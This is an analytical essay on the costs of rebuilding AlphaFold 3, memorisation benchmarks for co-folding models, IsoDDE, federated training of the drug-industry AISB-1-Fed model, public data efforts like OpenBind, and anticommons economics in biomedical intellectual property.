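Nobody seems to have added up the cost of repeatedly rebuilding AlphaFold 3, but a rough estimate is possible. The only reported total is about $17 million for OpenFold3's computing. The model was trained on around 300,000 experimental structures and the 13 million predicted structures in its public data. SandboxAQ, a company that contributed to the project, reports 40 million predicted structures, 40 million hours of ordinary processor time to generate data, and 5 million hours on GPUs (the chips that train most AI models) in addition to the time spent training the model itself. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, those 5 million hours alone come to $10 million, so most of the money probably went on data and experiments rather than the final training run.

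OpenDDE was far cheaper. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours, and the developers' description of their data preparation implies another 67,000. At the same price per GPU-hour, the total is roughly $1 million, excluding any failed experiments.

If each of the other four reimplementations cost between $1 million and $17 million in computing, and each of the five teams needed ten people for a year at $300,000 per person, the total is between $36 million and $100 million. Some of that money would have been spent anyway. The OpenFold team, for example, had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 even though its weights were public. If half of the spending would have happened anyway, DeepMind's decision to withhold AlphaFold 3 wasted between $18 million and $50 million. The staffing figures and the one-half are guesses, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

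Even the top of that range is small compared with the commercial stakes. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding, a hundred times as much.

Some of the money also paid for improvements. According to MIT News, the MIT team started from AlphaFold 3's approach, explored possible changes and kept the ones that raised accuracy most. The next version, Boltz-2, also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to its target. Other researchers have since built on Boltz-1 in ways that AlphaFold 3's terms prohibit. For example, *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) distills Boltz-1 into a model that needs fewer steps to produce a structure.

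Released data made later projects cheaper too. The OpenDDE developers trained their model on data from ByteDance and OpenFold, including some of the predicted structures that OpenFold had spent so much computing time on. This is probably one reason it cost so much less than OpenFold3.

Most of these gains did not depend on AlphaFold 3 being withheld. If DeepMind had released the training code and weights under a permissive licence in May 2024, the same people could have started improving the model right away, without first guessing its settings. The delay was arguably worse than the expense. Companies had no close substitute for about five months, and nobody outside DeepMind could retrain a model of this type on a full public version of the data until March 2026, almost two years after the paper.

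### Tests that needed a working copy

Outsiders could test AlphaFold 3 on drug-like molecules only once they had the weights. In February 2025, three months after the release, Peter Škrinjar and three colleagues posted Runs N' Poses, a benchmark to test whether co-folding models had learned general rules of how molecules bind or were mostly recalling examples from training.

The benchmark contains 2,600 high-resolution structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, all published after the cutoff date for the models' training data. Škrinjar and colleagues scored each structure by how closely it resembles its nearest match in the training data. The score is high if a training example has a molecule of similar shape and chemical features in the same place on a similar protein, and close to zero if no training example resembles it. A model that has learned general rules should stay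 accurate as the score falls.

It falls steeply instead, and the benchmark's developers concluded that the models largely memorise poses, as *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) recounts. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives more recent results for 90 molecules from the least familiar group. The researchers generated 25 predictions per model for each molecule and scored the one in which the model was most confident.

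| Model | Correct, out of 90 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 26 | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 25 | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 19 | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 14 | 15.6% |

AlphaFold 3 had scored 74.4% on the full benchmark. The two figures were calculated with somewhat different scoring rules, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With only 90 molecules, AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 are effectively tied, and even the lead over Protenix could be due to chance.

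The original server could not have supported this research. At ten predictions a day, one account would have needed 260 days to run each of the 2,600 cases once, and the server would have rejected any molecule not on its list.

Other researchers found flaws in the benchmark by working with it. *BioEmu2* (2026) removes 584 of the structures, more than a fifth, because scientists deposited them in the public database before the training cutoff, although they became public only later. Developers who selected training data by deposit date might have trained on them. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* points out that the similarity score describes the correct answer and not the model's prediction, so it can't show whether a particular wrong answer was copied from a training example. The paper proposes a score for each predicted pose.

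"Memorise" may also be too strong a word. Accuracy could drop on unfamiliar cases partly because those cases are harder in other ways. Researchers also disagree about whether AlphaFold 2 memorises, even though they have retrained a copy of it. Stephanie Wankowicz, who co-wrote the letter to *Nature*, told Science News that recreating AlphaFold 2 showed that it memorises structures. AlQuraishi, whose group recreated it, told GEN that it generalises quite well. When his group trained it only on proteins made of spirals (alpha helices), it could still roughly predict flat sheets (beta sheets), which were absent from its training data.

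The predictions from Runs N' Poses are also public, so other researchers can study them without running the models again. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) analyses 13,396 sets of 25 poses, covering 2,371 combinations of protein and molecule, and finds that a prediction is more likely to be right when a model's repeated attempts agree. A chemist can use this to decide which predictions to trust, but only if she can run the model many times.

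### IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs also benefited from the benchmark. When it announced IsoDDE in February 2026, it acknowledged that later tests of AlphaFold 3 had exposed a weakness on unfamiliar structures. Outsiders had found this weakness using the AlphaFold 3 weights, and the company used their test, Runs N' Poses, to show that it had made progress. Its headline result was more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of the test.

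In Isomorphic Labs' technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 on a set of 334 antibody structures, and almost 20 times as many as Boltz-2. It also predicted drug binding strength more accurately than physics-based simulations that start from an experimental structure, which IsoDDE doesn't need. Given only the sequence of the protein cereblon, it located a hidden pocket that another group had recently found by experiment. Researchers had targeted cereblon for 15 years, mainly through one other site.

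Jaderberg, now the company's president, told Scientific American that there are no plans to reveal the "secret sauce" behind these results. AlQuraishi was most impressed by the results on molecules unlike the training data. He called this "the really hard problem" and thought the company must have done something quite new.

Others disagreed about where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had been trying to get pharmaceutical companies' private structures, so nobody outside could tell how much extra data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. With a full-stack release, researchers could settle this by retraining the model without any private data. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* notes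 that Isomorphic offers outsiders no way to run IsoDDE, so they cannot repeat the published tests either. The answers to Runs N' Poses have also been public since 2025, so readers have to trust that the company kept them out of the model's development.

IsoDDE gives some support to *Nature*'s 2024 argument. Isomorphic had published AlphaFold 3 in a journal, with a long supplement on its methods, but announced IsoDDE, its next system, in a report that nobody can use to rebuild it. For other scientists, this is clearly worse than what *Nature* got from DeepMind. But Isomorphic may have disclosed less because five teams had rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its paper. If so, journals can't do much by relaxing their rules on code, since a company in that position would want to hide the method as well.

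Open models have caught up with part of what IsoDDE can do. OpenDDE's developers describe it as the first Apache-licensed model to reach IsoDDE's level of accuracy in co-folding. Their claim mainly concerns antibodies and other protein pairs, and they acknowledge a remaining gap even there. They could not run IsoDDE, so they compared their model with Isomorphic's published figures. Still, OpenDDE achieved its large lead over earlier open models on antibodies using public data and structures predicted by other models, which is some evidence for Corso's view.

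The results for small molecules are different. The OpenDDE developers found little correlation between a model's accuracy on protein pairs and its accuracy on drug poses, and they do not claim that OpenDDE is optimised for drug poses. It came last of the four models on the 90 unfamiliar molecules. ESMFold2, the best of the three open models, only matched AlphaFold 3, while IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

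## Closed consortia that train on data no one will publish

Open models are still weak on drug molecules unlike any in their training data. The best argument for a closed consortium is that drug companies have many unpublished structures that might help.

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the main public archive of protein structures, has over 240,000 entries. Only about 10,600 of them include an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Scientists added only about 3,000 of those after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, so newer models have few additional examples to learn from. Drug companies routinely produce such structures because chemists use them to decide how to change a compound. 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, cites industry estimates that drug companies' private collections may together be larger than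 the whole PDB. John Karanicolas of AbbVie says that his company's internal data are exactly what the PDB lacks, in a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*.

A company has good reason to keep its protein structures secret, because they would show competitors which proteins it is working on and which compounds look promising. It might still let competitors benefit from a model trained on them if nobody else could see the structures and it got a better model in return. But if that model were released to everyone, companies could use it without contributing, so few would contribute. On this view, the realistic choice is between a model shared only among contributors and no shared model.

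AlQuraishi accepts much of this, although he co-founded OpenFold to build open models. In a statement that Apheris published, he called data the key bottleneck and said drug companies have plenty of it but can't readily share it because of intellectual property concerns.

A company can also fine-tune an open model alone, so "none" is an overstatement. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* reports that the original OpenFold3 placed a drug molecule poorly in a human enzyme, phosphodiesterase 10. After fine-tuning on ten structures of the enzyme, the model predicted the correct pose and also improved on 17 structures it had not been trained on. The run cost less than $100 in computing. Companies can also try to license data, as Michael Schaarschmidt of Isomorphic Labs told Callaway (2026) his company does, in addition to using public and synthetic data. The argument for a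 consortium therefore depends on how much more a company gains by training with its competitors than by training alone.

### How federated learning works

Federated learning lets several companies train one model without showing each other their data. It works in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends every company the same copy of the model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own structures for a few steps, on its own machines. The weights of the copies start to differ.
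3. Each company sends its new weights, but no structures, to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the weights into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round.

The standard averaging rule, called federated averaging, gives more influence to companies with more data:

new weights = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is company k's weights after local training, n_k is the number of structures it trained on, and n is the total across all companies. If one company trains on 6,000 structures and ends with a value of 1.0 for a particular weight, and the other trains on 2,000 and ends with 2.0, the new value is (6,000 / 8,000) × 1.0 + (2,000 / 8,000) × 2.0 = 1.25. A simple average would give 1.5. The coordinator does the same calculation for every weight in the model.

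The AISB Network probably used this rule or something close to it, but Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, which describes the training, doesn't name the rule. 网易 describes the averaging as weighted but doesn't say how much weight each company received. Apheris' *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud* reports earlier trials comparing federated averaging with DiLoCo, a method that lets participants exchange model weights less often. Apheris recommended averaging when there are few participants and they can exchange model weights fairly often. The AISB Network had five participating companies, which exchanged model weights every ten training steps. However, Apheris also says it wanted all companies to contribute "equally", so it may have given each the same influence regardless of how much data each had. Each company supplied several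 thousand structures, so the two rules would probably have produced similar models.

If companies train their copies of a model for too long between weight exchanges, the copies become so different that averaging them produces a bad model. In Apheris' trials with Boltz-1, two simulated participants that exchanged weights every ten steps did as well as ordinary training on pooled data. With eight participants that had one GPU each, the same schedule failed. Training worked again when each participant either processed twice as much data per step or exchanged weights every five steps. Training collapsed when participants exchanged weights only every 40 steps.

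Unlike real drug companies, the participants in the Boltz-1 trials all had similar data. Apheris also tried OpenFold3 with two participants, one holding older PDB structures and the other newer ones. Their average training error matched what Apheris expected from pooled training, but a software bug at first kept Apheris from interpreting the accuracy on held-out structures.

The real training run used 80 GPUs, 16 for each company, for close to a month. That is about 58,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $115,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for OpenFold3. The companies have run the training more than once, so the published model may come from a later run. Coordinating the companies was harder than the computing. Each company's security staff had to approve the software, and a delay at one company held up the other four. The companies also stored their structures in different formats and had to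 agree on a common standard without looking at each other's files, which 网易 calls the hardest part.

A trained model can carry traces of its training data, so structures kept in-house may still leak. According to 网易, the team attacked its own model, trying to reconstruct training structures and to tell whether a given structure had been in the training set, and found no usable leak. To confirm that a compound was in the set, an attacker would already need its full experimental structure, which is most of the secret. This is reassuring, but members keep the weights and could try better attacks later.

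The best-known forerunner is MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with funding from a European public-private partnership. Ten companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained a small neural network to predict a molecule's biological activity from a list of its chemical features. According to 网易, the project showed that competitors could do federated learning together, but people in the industry generally thought the improvement was small. The outlet credits the AISB Network's larger gain mainly to a better base model, more mature software and improved training methods.

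The scarcity of public data probably helped too. Apheris says the private structures roughly tripled the drug-relevant data available for training. This estimate is generous because Apheris counts only approved and experimental drugs among the public structures, but its private structures include compounds from active projects, many of which will never reach that stage.

### The AISB result

AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned the second OpenFold3 preview on 20,167 private structures. They tested the resulting model, AISB-1-Fed, on 1,056 other private structures. *Nature* covered the result on 14 September 2026 in Ewen Callaway's article *Drug firms' secret data supercharge AI protein models*.

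The companies counted a prediction's interface as high-quality if the distances between the atoms of the protein and those of the drug molecule closely matched the real structure (a score of at least 0.8 out of 1). They counted its pose as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its true position. The table combines figures from Apheris and its *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data* with figures for Boltz-2 from NetEase (网易).

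| Model | High-quality interfaces | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 preview 2, before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| AISB-1-Fed | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Fine-tuning raised the number of correct poses from about 305 to 494 out of 1,056. AISB-1-Fed beat Boltz-2 by about 11 percentage points on interfaces and 10 on poses, differences too large to be due to chance with this many structures. AISB-1-Fed still got more than half of the poses wrong.

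The companies also checked whether newer public data could explain the gain. They fine-tuned the same base model only on PDB structures up to November 2025, and it did clearly worse than AISB-1-Fed, 网易 reports. Nobody had tuned AISB-1-Fed to predict how proteins fit together, but on 443 complexes of several proteins it got 62.6% of interfaces right, against about 40% for a public model. It may have learned something general from the private data, or the same proteins may turn up repeatedly in a company's projects.

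Outsiders can't check any of this, because they have neither the model nor the test structures. Apheris calls itself neutral because it develops no drugs and so doesn't compete with its customers, but it has a stake in the result, since it sells the software the companies used and advertises it with these figures. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. Their scientists can test the model on live projects, and AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have since joined a second project with the network.

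The lead over public models is harder to interpret because the test structures came from the same five companies as the training data. Each company chose test projects that were unlikely to appear in the others' training sets. But its test molecules may still resemble its own training molecules, because chemists at a company often reuse chemical building blocks and work on related proteins. The public models could not train on that data. The overlap hardly matters to a member company, which will use the model on its own kind of chemistry. But AISB-1-Fed's lead could be much smaller on a protein that none of the five companies has worked on.

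Members need to compare the shared model with the one each could have trained alone. Apheris says AISB-1-Fed beat every model fine-tuned on a single company's data, but its summary doesn't give the margin or show whether this held on each company's own projects. A model trained only on Takeda's data will naturally perform poorly on AbbVie's proteins, so Takeda needs to know whether the shared model beats its own model on its own proteins. A two-point gain there would barely justify the trouble of a consortium, while a ten-point gain would be a strong case for joining.

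According to NetEase, the companies had also not tested the model on public benchmarks or compared it with the latest rivals, so nobody can say how it ranks against models such as IsoDDE. Gabriele Corso, who now runs Boltz, finds the result believable because his team also saw clear improvement when it fine-tuned models on drug companies' private data. This is consistent with his earlier view that public data still leave room for improvement. OpenDDE's developers also report that co-folding models can be improved further with more data, larger models and more computing power.

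### Who owns the model and who may join

The companies in a project own the weights of the resulting model, according to Apheris. Contracts separate what each company contributed from what they made together. The network gives members no rights to each other's data, whereas a patent pool licenses its members' patents on common terms. Each company decides which computations may run on its own data.

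Each of the network's nine members chooses which projects to join and receives only the models from those projects. Apheris' *Powering the AI Structural Biology Consortium to Help Accelerate Drug Discovery* names Boehringer Ingelheim and Sanofi as early members, for instance, but neither was among the five companies that trained AISB-1-Fed. Academics get nothing directly. In 2025 *Nature* reported no plans to make the model available beyond member companies, and its summary, reproduced by Apheris, said the tool "won't be open to academics". AlQuraishi's lab is a partial exception, since it helped to adapt OpenFold3 for the project.

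Apheris invites other drug companies to join. Its public page says that members typically pay for computing and licences, and sometimes for sponsored research, but gives no prices. In practice a company also needs data worth contributing. The five companies that trained AISB-1-Fed each had several thousand structures, secure computing facilities and staff to prepare the data. A small biotech company with 30 structures might benefit most from joining but would have little to contribute.

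Eli Lilly's TuneLab, launched in September 2025, keeps its models closed but has looser terms of entry, since companies can join without a large data archive. NetEase reports that Lilly gives eligible small biotech companies free access to 18 models trained on proprietary data, which Lilly values at $1 billion. In return, the companies must contribute data, which Lilly uses to improve the models.

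The AISB Network announced its second project, AISB Bind, in September 2026. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson plan to train a model that predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Chemists would use it to pick promising compounds from large collections and then improve the best ones. The companies will train it on structures, on careful measurements of binding strength and potency, and on results from high-throughput screening, in which robots quickly test huge numbers of compounds.

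Private data may help even more here. Apheris says companies in its networks hold more than 100 million private binding measurements. Many are probably rough screening results, but no public project is likely to come close to that number soon.

### Paying for new public data

If drug companies won't publish their structures, governments and companies can pay scientists to produce new ones. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* describes an attempt to do this at industrial scale. Diamond, the UK's national synchrotron, leads the OpenBind consortium and uses its X-rays to see how molecules bind to proteins. According to 网易, OpenBind aims to produce more than 500,000 structures in five years and publish them all.

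OpenBind's first release, in May 2026, covered 699 compounds bound to a protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. It included binding strength measurements for 601 of them. OpenBind had produced 800 measurements in seven months, while similar datasets often used to take several years, according to Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery*.

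In August OpenBind released 717 more structures and a model, OpenBind-0, which it built on OpenFold3. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the code, weights, data and training recipes are all public under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenBind trained the model on the PDB and used the 717 new structures to test it, so the release doesn't yet show how much OpenBind's own data can improve a model.

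It does show where current models fail. The table gives the share of molecules for which at least one of a model's 25 predictions was correct.

| Protein | Model | Success with 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| EV-A71 2A protease | OpenBind-0 | 92.2% |
| FatA, an enzyme | Protenix | 39.4% |
| FatA | OpenBind-0 | 28.2% |
| FatA | OpenFold3 preview 2 | 14.5% |
| Polymerase from dengue virus | Co-folding models | 7.7% |
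| Polymerase from Zika virus | Co-folding models | 6.7% |

A success rate averaged over many proteins, like the 46.8% for AISB-1-Fed, can hide differences as large as these. On the two polymerases, the enzymes that copy the viruses' genomes, models often put the molecule in the wrong pocket or got the pocket's shape wrong. The developers also fine-tuned models on small molecular fragments bound to particular proteins, and the gains varied, so the phosphodiesterase 10 example, in which ten structures were enough, may not be typical.

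By the end of August 2026, nearly a quarter of the way through its five years, OpenBind had released 1,416 structures, about 0.3% of its goal of 500,000. Early output is a poor guide to what an automated laboratory will eventually produce, but OpenBind would have to speed up enormously to reach that goal. Its structures so far cover only a handful of proteins, whereas the private ones come from many drug projects at five companies.

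New structures may still be cheap by drug-industry standards. If OpenBind's whole £8 million grant had gone on the 1,416 structures released so far, each would have cost about £5,600. At that price, 20,167 structures would cost about £114 million, or £23 million for each of the five AISB companies. The cost per structure should fall a lot as production grows, but this estimate leaves out what OpenBind's partners contribute. The companies could probably afford a public collection as large as the private one they used, but they would have to share the benefit with every competitor, and the private structures had already been paid for.

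Some companies still support public data. Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, an open protein research group, lead LIGAND-AI, a partnership of 18 organisations. It plans to measure how drug-like molecules bind to thousands of human proteins, publish the data and train models on them, according to EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*. The Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the EU and industry, funds it. The partners announced the project in January 2026 and are working towards 2035, according to Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*. Because LIGAND-AI will produce new data, Pfizer's role doesn't disprove the claim that companies won't publish their archives, but it does show that drug companies will sometimes help create data that their competitors can use.

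### What members and outsiders get

| | AISB Network | OpenBind | LIGAND-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20,167 existing private structures | 1,416 new structures so far | New data on thousands of proteins, planned |
| Members get | A model that the participating companies own | The same public data and model as everyone else | The same public data as everyone else |
| Outsiders get | Summary results and some software fixes | Data, weights, code and training recipes | Data, as the project publishes them |

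A company that needs a better model this year gets far more from the AISB Network than from the two open projects. Each of the network's five companies contributed about 4,000 structures on average and within ten weeks received a model trained on five times as many. The open projects give their members little that outsiders don't get, apart from experience and probably some influence over which proteins to study. They are therefore hard to fund through membership fees alone, and both rely on public money.

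Outsiders get far more from the open projects. Anyone can use OpenBind's structures to train or test any current or future model. Each AISB company can reuse its structures only by itself or in another joint project. The closed network also depends on open work, because it started from OpenFold3. It has contributed to open work in return, such as by fixing a memory fault in NVIDIA's open-source software for federated learning. Apheris has also joined the OpenFold Consortium and helps it test open models on members' private data, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *OpenFold Expands AI for Biological Modeling Mission with Two New Members*.

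The argument for a closed consortium is therefore strong for data that already exist and weaker for data that someone still has to produce. It is also a stronger argument for keeping the structures secret than the weights. If the leak tests are right, publishing AISB-1-Fed would reveal little about any company's compounds, and the main reason to withhold it is that competitors would get it for free. Members could partly solve that problem by releasing the model after two or three years of exclusive use, though some companies might contribute less if they knew it would be released.

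The network could let outsiders learn more without releasing its model or data. Woody Sherman of OpenFold told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that the AISB model's performance would be public, but so far the network has published only scores on secret structures. If the companies ran AISB-1-Fed on OpenBind's 717 public structures and published every prediction, other scientists could score them and see whether private data helps with FatA or the dengue polymerase, where the open models do badly.

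## Intellectual property split among many owners

The five companies that trained AISB-1-Fed agreed by contract who would own it. Most research uses inputs whose owners have no such agreement. A team developing an AI-designed drug might need a structure-prediction model from one company, a patented laboratory method from a university, and a licence from whoever holds a patent on the drug's target. Any of these three owners could stop the project by refusing. Even if all of them agree, their combined fees may exceed what the project is worth.

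The law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned about this problem in *Science* in 1998. They called it an anticommons, a resource that people underuse because many owners can each block its use. It is the reverse of a shared pasture, which people overgraze because nobody can keep anyone else out. Heller's original example was Moscow after communism, where traders sold goods from street kiosks while shops stood empty, because several parties held rights over each shop and a tenant needed them all to agree. Heller and Eisenberg feared something similar in biomedicine, where universities and companies were patenting gene fragments and research tools. They found more than 100 US patents that used the term "adrenergic receptor" in their claims, the part of a patent that defines what it covers. Adrenergic receptors are a family of proteins that many heart and asthma drugs act on.

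A patent thicket is a dense set of overlapping patents that a company has to work through to make a product. A thicket can cause an anticommons but doesn't have to, because companies that need each other's patents often swap licences. A monopoly over an essential input is a different problem. The owner may charge a lot or refuse to license it, but the user has only one party to negotiate with. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, similarly distinguish needing one key patent from needing many lesser ones. The distinction matters for policy because combining many owners' patents doesn't stop a single owner from charging too much.

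### A pricing model

A simple economic model of owners whose inputs are useful only together goes back to Augustin Cournot in 1838. In this model, every research project needs an input from each of n owners. Each owner sets a fee, and the fees add up to P. The share of projects that go ahead is Q = 1 − P, so all go ahead if the inputs are free and none do if P is 1. Licensing costs the owners nothing.

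An owner who charges a fee p earns p × (1 − P). Raising the fee slightly brings in more from the projects that still go ahead, in proportion to 1 − P, but loses the fee p from each project that drops out. The owner stops raising it when the two effects balance, at p = 1 − P. All the owners face the same choice, so they all charge the same fee and P = np. Substituting gives p = 1 − np, and therefore:

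p = 1/(n + 1), P = n/(n + 1), Q = 1/(n + 1)

| Arrangement | Total price | Projects that go ahead | Owners' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two separate owners | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Five separate owners | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/36 |
| Five owners in a pool | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Free release of all inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Five separate owners together charge more than a single owner would, and earn less. Each charges 1/6. If one of them cut its fee by 0.01, more projects would go ahead, and the other four would gain about 0.0067 between them. The owner that made the cut would lose about 0.0001, so it has no reason to do so alone.

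A patent pool fixes this by having the owners license all their patents together on common terms and divide the income, so they set the price as a single owner would. Three times as many projects go ahead, and the owners earn almost twice as much. But only half as many projects go ahead as under free release.

The model also shows why pools are hard to complete. If four owners form a pool and the fifth stays out, there are in effect two sellers, and each earns 1/9. The fifth owner keeps all of its 1/9, whereas an equal share of a complete pool would be 1/20. The four members split their 1/9 and get 1/36 each, the same as they earned before they formed the pool. Each owner would therefore prefer to stay out while the others join.

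Free release by one owner lowers the total price only slightly. If one of the five gives its input away, the other four each raise their fee from 1/6 to 1/5, so the total falls from 5/6 to 4/5.

The model assumes the inputs already exist, so its biggest omission is the incentive to invent them. Suppose each of the five inputs cost 0.04 to invent. Inventing one would be worthwhile for members of a complete pool, who would earn 0.05 each, but not for separate owners, who would earn about 0.028 each. Under free release, inventors would earn nothing, so somebody else would have to pay. The projects would be worth 0.5 in total and the inputs would cost 0.2, so public funding would be worthwhile, but only if a government could tell in advance which inputs to fund.

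The model also assumes that every input is essential. If users can choose between two inputs, the owners compete and prices fall, and pooling the two inputs would raise prices again. Real owners also bargain, and often charge universities less than companies. Finding the owners takes time and money, which makes fragmentation worse than in the model, though some users never ask for a licence.

### Restrictions on genes and mice

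The best evidence on whether ownership holds back later research comes from genetics. In 1999 the company Celera began sequencing the human genome in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project posted its sequences online within a day. Celera disclosed a draft genome in 2001 but restricted its data by contract. Anyone could look at the data after promising not to pass them on, and academics could use them in non-commercial research. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, which everyone expected to happen by 2003.

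Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how much a short restriction affects later work. Celera's terms covered 1,682 genes. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each gene's links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year as Celera's. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

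Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical value. Williams therefore ran two more tests. One followed the same genes over time and showed that research on them increased when the restrictions ended. The other compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with 635 that it reached in 2003. The two groups had looked equally promising beforehand, but scientists still knew less about the second group years later. Williams concludes that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

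After Celera entered the race, the public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition. Williams does not try to weigh this benefit against the harm, so her findings don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. She suggests that a lump-sum reward might have worked better than the restrictions. For example, a government could have paid Celera to put its genes in the public domain.

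Patents on genes did much less harm, if any. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found no important effect on later research on average. Companies tend to patent genes that already look valuable, so the study compared 4,858 genes from successful US patent applications with 10,666 that appeared only in unsuccessful ones. Scientists had studied both groups about equally before the applications. Afterwards, the numbers of papers and clinical trials were close enough to rule out an average difference of more than about 2% in either direction. Patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to feature in a diagnostic test, from a base of 12%, which is weak evidence of some harm.

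A second comparison used the fact that some patent examiners are much more lenient than others and that applicants can't choose their examiner. It also found little effect on papers and trials, but it was less precise and could not rule out a fall of up to 42% in diagnostic tests.

Sampat and Williams think Celera's contracts did more harm than patents because the contracts banned redistribution, which kept Celera's sequences out of the open databases that researchers used. Applicants for gene patents had to list the DNA sequence, which then appeared in those databases whether or not they got the patent. This explanation is plausible, but the patents may also have been narrower or easier to get around than critics feared. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that Bristol Myers had abandoned research on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of conflicts with patent holders. The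 same report covered the company's deal with the firm Athersys for a method of working with such proteins without infringing the patents.

DuPont controlled patents on two ways of making genetically engineered mice, called Cre-lox and Onco, and later relaxed its terms for academics. At first, researchers needed costly licences and had to report their progress to the company every year. After DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont also gave up its claims to "reach-through" rights, which cover later discoveries made with a tool.

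Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared later research on these mice with research on mice made in other ways. A 2009 draft of the study measures citations to the paper that first described each of 2,171 mice. After the agreements, citations for DuPont's types of mouse rose by 30% relative to the others. Citations by senior authors who had not cited that mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had rose by 13%, an increase that could be due to chance. The new citing papers also covered a wider range of topics. In the published version, Murray and colleagues add that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is some evidence against the worry about incentives, although academics who make mice for their own research may care little about licence income.

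Only 130 of the 2,171 mice were of DuPont's two types. The agreements also made these mice available through a large non-profit supplier, so some of the increase may have come from easier delivery rather than from the lighter terms.

Celera and DuPont each controlled what they restricted, so these two cases are examples of monopoly, not of an anticommons. The gene-patent study doesn't test Heller and Eisenberg's theory very directly either, because four biotech firms filed 88% of the applications. The study also compared individual genes, so it can't show what happens to a project that needs licences for twenty of them.

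### Researchers who ignore patents

Surveys come closer to testing the theory, because they can cover all the patents that affect a researcher's work. Cohen and Walsh review several, including their own 2005 survey, with Charlene Cho, of 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government labs and non-profits. Only 5% regularly checked whether anyone had patented what they needed for their research. Of the 381 who answered a question about the previous two years, 32 thought they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent. Four of these had changed their approach and five had delayed an experiment by more than a month, but none had abandoned a line of research. Respondents reported only one fee charged by a patent holder, and it was at most $100.

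These researchers were at legal risk, because a US court had ruled in 2002 that universities have no general exemption from patent law. But patent holders apparently didn't think academics were worth pursuing.

The same researchers had much more trouble getting physical materials, such as cell lines and drugs, from other scientists. The owner had refused the most recent request in 19% of cases, and each year about one researcher in 14 abandoned a project because another academic would not share. Whether the material was patented made no clear difference, but labs in more competitive fields were less likely to get what they asked for. Cohen, Walsh and Cho also questioned 93 academics who worked on three proteins of great commercial interest. Only 3% had stopped a project in the past two years because of a patent, but 30% had not received the last material they requested.

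Cohen and Walsh explain this by separating the legal right to exclude people from the practical ability to do so. A patent holder has to find out about an infringement and then enforce the patent, while someone who holds the only copy of a cell line or dataset can exclude others by not sending it.

A later review, *Whither the Research Anticommons?*, also concludes that the predicted anticommons has not emerged to a significant extent. It adds that falling public funding may make more patenting necessary to attract private investment. The evidence is weaker for companies, which have more to lose from a lawsuit and are more attractive targets for one. Among clinical researchers, those who developed diagnostic tests commercially were more likely to drop work because of patents. Surveys also tend to miss projects that nobody started because licensing looked hopeless.

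### Model licences and secret data

A closed AI model is more like a cell line than a gene patent, because its developer can easily exclude people by withholding the weights or closing an account. The evidence from genetics therefore gives more reason to worry about restrictions on models and data than about patents on them.

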